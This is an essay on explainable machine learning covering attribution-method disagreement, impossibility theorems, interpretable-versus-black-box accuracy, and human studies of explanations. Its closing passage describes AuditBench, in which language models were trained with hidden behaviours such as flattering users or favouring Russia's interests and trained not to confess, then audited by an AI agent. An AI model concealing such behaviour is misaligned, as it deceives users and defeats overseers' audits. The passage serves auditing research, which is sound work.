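*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compares LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no correlation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

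Some of this disagreement is expected. On the criminal records, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contribution, so both rankings can be right, as with Ancona and colleagues' two investments. A user faced with this kind of disagreement hasn't yet decided whether to ask about sensitivity or contribution.

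People often seem to choose between explanations arbitrarily. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for a network trained on the criminal records to 25 people, most of whom had experience with these tools, and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Someone could therefore choose whichever explanation makes a decision look best.

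Even when attribution methods agree, they may not reflect what the model computes, since several methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, which lets developers control disagreement. Users then have fewer conflicting explanations to resolve, but they still need separate evidence that the explanations are faithful.

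Explanations can also differ because the models do. Sawant and Krejčí note that equally accurate models trained on the same data can produce quite different rankings of the variables. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that some of this disagreement is unavoidable when variables are strongly correlated. Suppose that income and spending almost always rise together, and that one model relies on income while an equally accurate one relies on spending. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and spending first for the other, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. No ranking can be faithful and stable and still put every pair of variables in order, so one requirement has to be given up, for example by treating the two variables as tied.

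This instability matters less to a rejected applicant than to a scientist who wants to learn from the ranking which variables affect the outcome in the world. The bank used one particular model, and the applicant needs a ranking that is faithful to that model, even if another model would have led to a different one.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients can't show

The most general result against attribution is a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It covers methods that are complete and linear. As with integrated gradients, a method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the interventional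 version of SHAP meet both conditions. The conditional version of SHAP isn't linear in this sense, because it can give credit to a variable that the model ignores.

The theorem is about questions such as "would raising this variable slightly raise the output?" or "does the output depend on this variable at all near this input?" Someone who answers by tossing a coin is right half the time whichever answer is true. The theorem states that no rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee better results than random guessing over all the models in question. This holds under two main conditions:

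- The variable can take a continuous range of values near the input, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small neighbourhood in question. A black image or a set of training data normally meets this condition.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are, but models restricted to weighted sums are not.

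The reason is easiest to see with one input variable. Completeness then requires the score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, whatever the model does in between. The table compares four models at $x=1$ with a baseline of 0.

| Model | Score for $x$ | Gradient at 1 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $\min(2x,\,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
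| $2x$ up to 0.75, then $3-2x$ | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then $2-2x$ | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.2 |

In the first three models, the score is 1, but raising $x$ can increase the output, leave it unchanged or reduce it. In the last model, the score is 0, although the output is sensitive to $x$. With several variables, linearity lets the same argument apply to each variable in turn. Whatever a model does near the input, changing its behaviour near the baseline can give the score any value.

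People do read scores this way in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is invalid in general.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be less awkward than the functions in the table, but Bilodeau and colleagues also show failures on average over a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The scores can still be calculated correctly. In all three models, a score of 1 gives the difference from the baseline, but it doesn't show the effect of small changes.

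The gradient does better on that question because it gives the right answer for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with altered inputs. To find out whether an extra £2,000 of income would change its decision, a bank can run the model with the higher income. This takes one run, while explaining the same prediction with Kernel SHAP may take thousands.

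### Attention weights in language models

A picture of an attention head's weights in a language model looks like a saliency map for text. According to Barez and colleagues, such pictures became popular with the arrival of transformers and soon led to a dispute over whether they explain anything, much like the earlier dispute over saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that several groups found heads whose attention followed sentence structure, and that at least one group confirmed the connection with a causal test. Others published papers on the limitations of attention as an explanation in 2019, and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the papers in that debate.

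An attention weight shows where a head reads from, but not how much it copies. Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to a word whose vector has magnitude 0.1, and weight 0.1 to a word whose vector has magnitude 5. The contributions have magnitudes 0.09 and 0.5, so the word with the smaller weight contributes more. Saphra and Wiegreffe say researchers have long had ways to address some of the problems with attention weights by taking the rest of the model's computation into account.

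In later layers, a word's position also contains information from other words. When an induction head continues "Mrs" with "Dursley", a map of its attention weights would highlight the earlier "Dursley" without showing that the head attended to it because the word before it was "Mrs". Mechanistic researchers still present attention patterns as attributions, but Saphra and Wiegreffe find that these researchers more often support them with causal tests.

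### Attribution as a source of clues

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to conclusions drawn from attribution scores alone. In the best-known successes of attribution, researchers used the scores to identify a possible problem, then ran a separate test to check it. They did this with LIME on the newsgroup classifier and with Grad-CAM on the network that sorted doctors from nurses.

A misleading map does limited harm when it only suggests a hypothesis, because the test that follows should catch the error. But a map that shows nothing suspicious can't establish that a model has no faults, because a variable can score zero and still matter, and nobody runs a follow-up test for a fault the map didn't show. Using attribution to find faults is therefore easier to justify than using it to certify that a model has none.

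The defence also depends on asking an exact question. "Which pixels are important?" could mean which ones the output is most sensitive to (the gradient), which ones account for the difference from a black image (integrated gradients), or which ones, if removed, would most reduce the accuracy of a newly trained network (ROAR). Much of the conflict between tests comes from judging an answer to one question by the standard of another. Galinkin is more pessimistic and concludes that relying on current methods may be worse than not using them, partly because people tend to believe even wrong explanations.

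### Benchmarks with a known answer

The dispute would be easier to settle with models whose correct explanation is known in advance. A few existing tests come close. Ribeiro and colleagues used models limited to ten words per prediction, Hooker and colleagues used artificial data with four informative variables, and Yona and Greenfeld built images in which only one object determines the label. All of these are much simpler than the models people want explained.

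Building the data also doesn't guarantee that we know which object the model uses. Yona and Greenfeld point out that they know the right map only because a network can't be accurate on their tasks without using the right object. This reasoning holds for the digits and shapes, where accuracy was 99%. But their network for pairs of photographs was right about 77% of the time, so it may have used the wrong object on some images, and a faithful map would then highlight the wrong object too.

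A stronger benchmark would test one precise question, such as whether a 10% increase in a given variable would raise the output. Researchers can find the true answer for any model by making the change and running it, so they could score explanation methods on large networks as well as toy ones. The benchmark should also include direct querying, with the same number of model runs as the method it is compared with. If SHAP or integrated gradients predicted the answers better than direct querying, users would have good reason to rely on them for that question. Bilodeau and colleagues' results suggest that direct querying will often do better on questions about behaviour near an input.

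## Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Nobody would need to explain a black box if a readable model predicted just as well. Breiman doubted that one usually would, writing in a 2001 essay that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. When DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, it drew the same idea as a curve, with neural networks at the accurate but unreadable end and decision trees at the opposite end. Rudin objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* that the curve was not based on data, since neither axis had a scale and DARPA had named no dataset.

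Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the trade-off between accuracy and readability disappears for most tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as patient records) if the outcomes are partly random. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared complex models with only two very limited kinds of simple model: linear models, which can't show that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, and trees grown by CART's greedy method.

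Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, offered contrary evidence in a comment on Breiman's essay. He reported that all his models using 27 to 36 characteristics of a borrower did equally well on test data. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception. Fair Isaac, now FICO, later held a public competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), an account of a talk by Rudin published by the professional society INFORMS, her team matched the black boxes with scoring systems that fit on one slide.

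### Why a large set of good models may include a simple one

Rudin's explanation uses an idea from Breiman's own essay. Breiman noticed that very different models often have almost the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He took it as a reason to distrust statisticians who infer nature's mechanism from a single fitted model, since another model might fit equally well and suggest a different mechanism. Rudin points out that if there are many good models, some of them may be easy to read.

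Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, make this precise. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the average error of model $f$ on the training data and $\hat f$ the best model of the kinds under consideration. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a tolerance $\theta$ of the best:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\{f : \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

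The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of all the possible models that belong to this set. The argument then has four steps:

1. When outcomes are partly random, a model's measured error varies more from one sample to another, and complex models do worse on new cases because they fit the randomness.
2. People therefore restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model, and a larger fraction of those models are about equally good.
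3. Simple models can often approximate complex ones closely. A tree with few leaves may give nearly the same answers as one with many.
4. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes some of these simple approximations, so choosing one costs little accuracy.

Randomness can enlarge the set. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 16%, and a tenth of the outcomes then flip at random. A model with error $e$ now has an error of $0.9e+0.1(1-e)=0.1+0.8e$, so the two errors become 18% and 22.8%, and the difference shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. With a tolerance of 5 points, the second model was outside the set and is now inside it. Semenova and colleagues prove that such flips can't make the true Rashomon set smaller, though they may leave it unchanged.

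The last step is a matter of counting. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the complex models are good, and the $N$ simple models are spread among them like a random sample. The chance that none of the simple models is good is

$$(1-r)^N .$$

With 1,000 simple models and $r=0.53\%$, this probability is about 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for unrepresentative training data, Semenova and colleagues conclude that there is at least a 99% chance that the best simple model will be close to the best complex one. With 100,000 simple models, $r$ needs to be only 0.0053% for the same guarantee.

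The researchers acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones, so they also prove a version with more realistic conditions. This version assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model's answers changes its error only slightly. Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set guarantees more simple models with nearly the same error. The guarantee depends on the set being large, and "simple" here has a mathematical meaning, such as fewer leaves or a lower-degree polynomial, so a simple model can still be hard for a doctor to follow.

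### Testing the argument on 38 datasets

Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 classification datasets from a public repository. They trained five kinds of model on each: logistic regression, CART trees, random forests, boosted trees (sums of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and support vector machines. They couldn't measure the Rashomon set for all five kinds together, so they estimated it for decision trees seven questions deep by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data, with a 5% tolerance.

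Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the five kinds of model had accuracies within about 5 percentage points of each other, and did about as well on test data as on training data. But all five also did well at telling handwritten 4s from 9s, where the ratio was tiny. Based on these results, the researchers suggest checking whether several standard methods do about equally well on a dataset. If they do, a search for an accurate simple model is probably worth the computation.

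The experiment supports the pattern better than it supports the counting argument. A "large" ratio here meant about $10^{-37}$%, because there are so many possible trees. At that ratio, the random-sample calculation would need more than $10^{39}$ simple models, so something else must explain why simple models did well. The more realistic theorem depends on how closely simple models approximate the good complex ones, which Semenova and colleagues don't measure directly.

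Five points is also a large gap to call "similar". In a hospital that classifies 10,000 patients, it could mean 500 more mistakes. Whether the readable model is still worth using depends on what people can do with it, such as catching an error like the asthma rule.

### Noisy and clean problems

Rudin limits her claim to what she calls noisy problems, in which two cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. For example, two defendants with the same age and record may behave differently after release. In a clean problem, the input determines the answer, as when the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a chair. She classes vision and language as clean, and accepts that complex neural networks dominate in these areas and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

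More noise does not always mean a larger Rashomon set, however. Semenova and colleagues studied a model that separates two groups by a cut-off on one measurement, where each group's values follow a bell curve. If the curves are far apart, almost any cut-off between them works. If they overlap heavily, every cut-off is about equally bad. The set of near-best cut-offs is smallest in between, when the averages are about two standard deviations apart, though they checked this only numerically and did not prove it. This fits their finding that some clean datasets also have large Rashomon sets.

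By Rudin's definition, clean and noisy problems can also involve the same kind of data. Whether a mammogram shows a lump now is a nearly clean problem, but whether the patient will develop cancer in a few years is a noisy one. According to INFORMS, Rudin's team found that a black-box model that predicted future breast cancer from mammograms relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. The team then built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and it performed "nearly as well".

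Some clean problems defeat a particular kind of readable model but not all of them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many variables. One of the 38 datasets, Monks-2, is an artificial example. A case is positive if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. Adding one attribute's score would have to raise the total when one other attribute is present and lower it when two others are, which a fixed score can't do. But if a model can also score pairs, it can start at −3.5, add 3 for each attribute that has its first value, and subtract 2 for each pair that both do. The total for $n$ such attributes is

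$$-3.5+3n-2\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which is 0.5 when $n=2$ and negative otherwise. The five standard methods differed widely on Monks-2, although a one-sentence rule solves it completely. A poor result from one readable method therefore doesn't establish that accuracy requires a black box.

### What benchmarks on tabular data show

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older result by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. This may reassure readers who want a transparent model, but such a model may still lose up to a tenth of the predictive power.

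Recent comparisons have used stronger readable models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, over 68,500 runs in total, and found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. Readable models therefore don't always do worse, but they may still be slightly less accurate on average.

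Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more variables, although this advantage had narrowed over time, and additive models remained competitive on smaller datasets. These results depend on how carefully the researchers in each paper tuned the two models.

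In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They compared these methods only with each other, so their results can't show how much accuracy people give up by avoiding black boxes, but they do show that the choice of readable method matters. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a modern form of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. On the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that directly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

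The strongest evidence that readable models are less accurate comes from a public leaderboard. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 real prediction tasks from 1,053 datasets used in earlier research. It rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets. The table shows the October 2026 scores listed in *TabAbax* (2026) and the share of datasets on which the EBM would be expected to beat each method, based on their ratings. Each EBM and boosted-tree entry combines several tuned models.

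| Method | Kind | Elo | Gap to the best method on each dataset | Expected wins for the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 4.4% | 2% |
| TabAbax | Pretrained neural network | 1,676 | 11.1% | 8% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% | 29% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% | 35% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% | – |

The EBM is not far behind the boosted trees, which were the usual choice for tabular data for years. The pretrained networks at the top are a bigger challenge to Rudin's view. They are trained on a great many tables and make predictions for a new table by using its rows as context, much as a language model uses a prompt. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems and couldn't. On this leaderboard, the pretrained networks clearly outperform every other kind of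 model.

The scores don't show how large the loss in accuracy is on the problems Rudin has in mind. Elo reflects how often a method wins, not by how much. The gap is measured relative to a method's own error, so it exaggerates differences on clean problems. Reducing an error of 0.010 to 0.005 gives a gap of 50%, while reducing one of 0.30 to 0.29 gives about 3%. A noisy dataset may therefore show almost no gap while a few clean ones raise the average. Splitting the 51 datasets by how predictable their outcomes are would test her claim directly.

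*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) objects to such benchmarks for a different reason, that they use fixed data. In practice, people inspect a model, find mistakes in the data and retrain it, as Rudin's team did with New York's power grid. A leaderboard can't measure how much a readable model gains from this process, though the gain exists only when experts inspect the model.

### What concept bottlenecks lose

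For photographs, readable models have to contain a neural network, and there is less evidence that they can be as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites concept bottleneck models among the methods that make vision networks more interpretable without losing accuracy. Koh and colleagues found this for knee x-rays but not quite for birds. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, and the best bottleneck model 19.9%. The error was 24.0% when the researchers trained the model's two halves separately, so that the half that predicts the species learned only from the true concepts.

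The better score may come partly from information that the concepts aren't supposed to contain, a problem researchers call leakage. The first half of the network outputs a probability for each concept, not a yes or no. It could give 0.91 for "red wing" on one species and 0.97 on another, and the second half could learn to tell the species apart by that difference. A person reading the concepts would see a red wing in both cases.

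In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues gave a network only two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and had it classify the other digits as odd or even. Both concepts are false for all of these digits, so they should be useless, but the network did clearly better than guessing.

Leakage also makes correcting a concept by hand less useful. Replacing 0.91 with 1 erases the extra information along with the error, so a correction can make the final answer worse. Forcing every concept to be exactly 0 or 1 prevents leakage, but the model then loses whatever accuracy the extra information provided. The loss is smaller when the list of concepts is more complete, which requires more labelling.

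### Weight-sparse transformers

Concept labels don't help with language models, because nobody could list every concept the models need. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried restricting the connections within the network instead. Barez and colleagues class this approach as interpretability by design, although the resulting networks still need mechanistic analysis before anyone can read them.

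Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited how many activations could be nonzero at once. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few others, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

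To find the circuit for a task, they deleted as many parts of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that task at a fixed level. They replaced each deleted part by its average activation, so it could no longer respond to the input. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons in an early layer, one to detect that a mark is present and another to tell single marks from double ones. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. This circuit could do the task alone, and removing its few connections from the full model made the model fail.

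Gao and colleagues compared their sparse models with ordinary transformers that predicted text about equally well. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks improved both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

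Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, partly because chips for neural networks are built to multiply full grids of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. That much computation rules out training a leading language model this way. The researchers therefore also reported preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between their activations.

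The Differential Backpack, the 2026 language model built from readable word senses, also still predicts less well than an ordinary model of equal size.

### What would settle the question for language and vision

Rudin's theory doesn't settle the question for these fields. It guarantees accurate simple models when the Rashomon set is large, but when the set is small, such models may or may not exist. One readable network that matched the best ordinary one would refute the trade-off, but repeated failures to build one might only mean that researchers hadn't found the right design. Treating those failures as proof would resemble a mistake that Rudin attributes to Breiman, who took the limits of one algorithm, CART, for the limits of all decision trees.

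A fair test would train readable and ordinary networks on the same data and compare them twice, once with equal numbers of weights and once with equal computation. Gao and colleagues' models look much better at equal accuracy than they would at equal computation. The test would also cover several network sizes, since an accuracy gap that shrinks as networks grow would suggest an engineering problem, while one that persists or widens would suggest a real trade-off.

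Researchers would also have to measure how much of a readable model's accuracy comes from its readable part. For a concept bottleneck, that means testing how well the second half of the network does when it receives only yes-or-no concepts. For a sparse transformer, it means measuring how much of the model's whole behaviour the known circuits can reproduce, beyond a few hand-picked tasks. Without that check, a network could match the best ordinary model by doing most of its computation in parts that nobody can read.

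## Do explanations help people judge a model?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the person reading it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give explanations to some people and not to others, then compare how well the two groups judge the model or make decisions with it. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people when they introduced LIME. All three favoured LIME, but none had a separate group that saw no explanations.

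### LIME's experiments with people

The first experiment used the two newsgroup classifiers, one of which scored higher on test messages but did worse on new web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each person looked at six messages, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Some people saw explanations from LIME, and others saw explanations from a simpler method that deletes words one at a time. The researchers picked the messages either at random or with SP-LIME. With 100 people in each setting, every group was good at choosing the better classifier, and the group that saw LIME's explanations of messages picked by SP-LIME did best.

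People might also have chosen well from the messages and predictions alone. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants missed the fault in these data even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes.

In the second experiment, similar people tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten messages with explanations and marked words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked, and showed each new version to five more people. After three rounds they had 250 classifiers, and average accuracy on the web pages had improved. Each person spent an average of 3.6 minutes on a round. Explanations suited this task well because people only had to recognise that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

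For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever a photograph had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

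| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but a second look at the same pictures might have made some students more suspicious even without the explanations. The fault was also fairly easy to guess, since 12 students had thought of it before seeing any explanation.

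### When a clear model hides its mistakes

Most people use a model to help them make a decision, not to inspect it for faults. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether a readable model makes such decisions easier.

Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model, a weighted sum fitted to real sales. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its output. The model used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The groups saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

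In the first experiment, people who could see the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw the eight-variable black box. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, although doing so would have improved their estimates. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

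The last apartment tested whether people would notice a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at \$700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who saw the weights could work this out, yet they corrected the price less than people who didn't see them. Later experiments looked into why.

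| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Did people who saw the weights correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Divided the prices by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warned some people that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no difference with it |

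Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd layout. The warning in the fourth experiment pointed out the layout, and the disadvantage disappeared.

These results count against an important argument for readable models, that their users can catch mistakes. They don't undermine Caruana's account of the pneumonia model, where researchers studied the graphs before any hospital relied on them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their model's weakness in the same way, by reading its weights, and say this would have been harder with a black box. The participants, by contrast, were members of the public who were paid \$2.50 or less to price a dozen or so apartments. Doctors or loan officers who use the same model every day might learn where it goes wrong.

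### Faults that nobody suspects

Someone checking a new model usually doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models on images with an added cue that revealed the correct label, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of a child below the age of puberty.

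For the study with people, the researchers used models that identify dog breeds. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on misleading cues and did not warn the other. Participants saw only the predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad's saliency maps, a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes. The table shows the median ratings.

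| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the faulty model, whose median rating fell from 4 to 3. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. Only the group with both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected the faulty model.

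A fault is hard to find unless someone already suspects it, as the hospital tag shows. A saliency map can highlight the tag only on an X-ray that has one. When Adebayo and colleagues compared maps directly, without participants, the maps usually marked the tag on those X-rays but gave no clear sign of the fault on others. Someone therefore has to suspect the tag first and then choose X-rays that contain it. Even that person could be misled, because the maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that ignored it. In the husky experiment, the students saw explanations for photographs that contained snow, and nearly half already suspected the snow.

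### Saliency maps and radiologists

Doctors might want a saliency map to check that a model is using the right part of an X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. Three others outlined the findings separately, so the researchers could compare how closely the maps and the radiologists matched the reference.

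The study scored the maps and the radiologists on overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area, as in network dissection. Hit rate is the proportion of cases where the map's brightest point, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the correct outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. For one finding, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

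The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the hardest to interpret. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the model would score the first higher for having a device 96.9% of the time, but the brightest point of the map was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Either the map was misleading or the model recognised devices by something else in the picture, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. If the model used something else, a map that pointed away from the device would be faithful and a useful warning.

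The study measures whether these maps highlight what a radiologist would highlight, which is a test of plausibility. No doctor made a diagnosis with them, so the study can't show whether a doctor with a map makes fewer mistakes than one with only the model's prediction.

### Explanations as an aid to decisions

Other researchers have compared people who get an AI's answer with people who also get an explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes a meta-analysis of 44 such studies from nine papers. People did better with the AI and its explanations than with no help, but not significantly better than with the AI's output alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a more recent meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, which also found no significant improvement from adding explanations.

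Those are averages, and individual studies differ. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit. It cites a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations improved decisions, and a study in which they didn't help people spot misclassified online toxicity.

Guo and colleagues offer a theory of when an explanation can help. Suppose a decision earns a score $u(a,s)$ that depends on the action $a$ and the true state of the world $s$. The best average score that anyone could reach with the information $V$ is

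$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big].$$

An explanation $Z$ is computed from the input $X$ and the prediction $\hat Y$, so it contains no information that they don't. Guo and colleagues therefore prove that

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}.$$

A perfect decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. The explanation can only help people who don't make full use of that information, and it can raise their score by at most the gap between that score and the best possible one.

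Suppose a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for not doing a biopsy. An X-ray divides patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of disease and the other with a 10% chance. A doctor who ignores the X-ray does best by never doing a biopsy, which scores 0.5. The best policy is to biopsy only the first group, which scores ½(0.7) + ½(0.5) = 0.6 on average. If the X-ray is the only information available, no explanation can raise the average above 0.6, so a doctor who already averages 0.59 can gain at most 0.01.

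Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, a task they did badly without help. Highlighting important words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, because the explanations added very little to what people had already picked up from the text.

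The experiment with fake reviews also included a group that saw randomly chosen words highlighted, and that group's accuracy rose by 7 points. Much of the benefit may not have come from what the explanations revealed about the model. A trial that compares explanations only with no explanations could not show this.

### Auditing a model with interpretability tools

Mechanistic researchers test their tools in a similar way, by planting a flaw in a language model and asking others to find it, as in the Anthropic experiment that Amodei describes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in an earlier exercise of this kind. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and people can't repeat the search on the same model once they know the answer.

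Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

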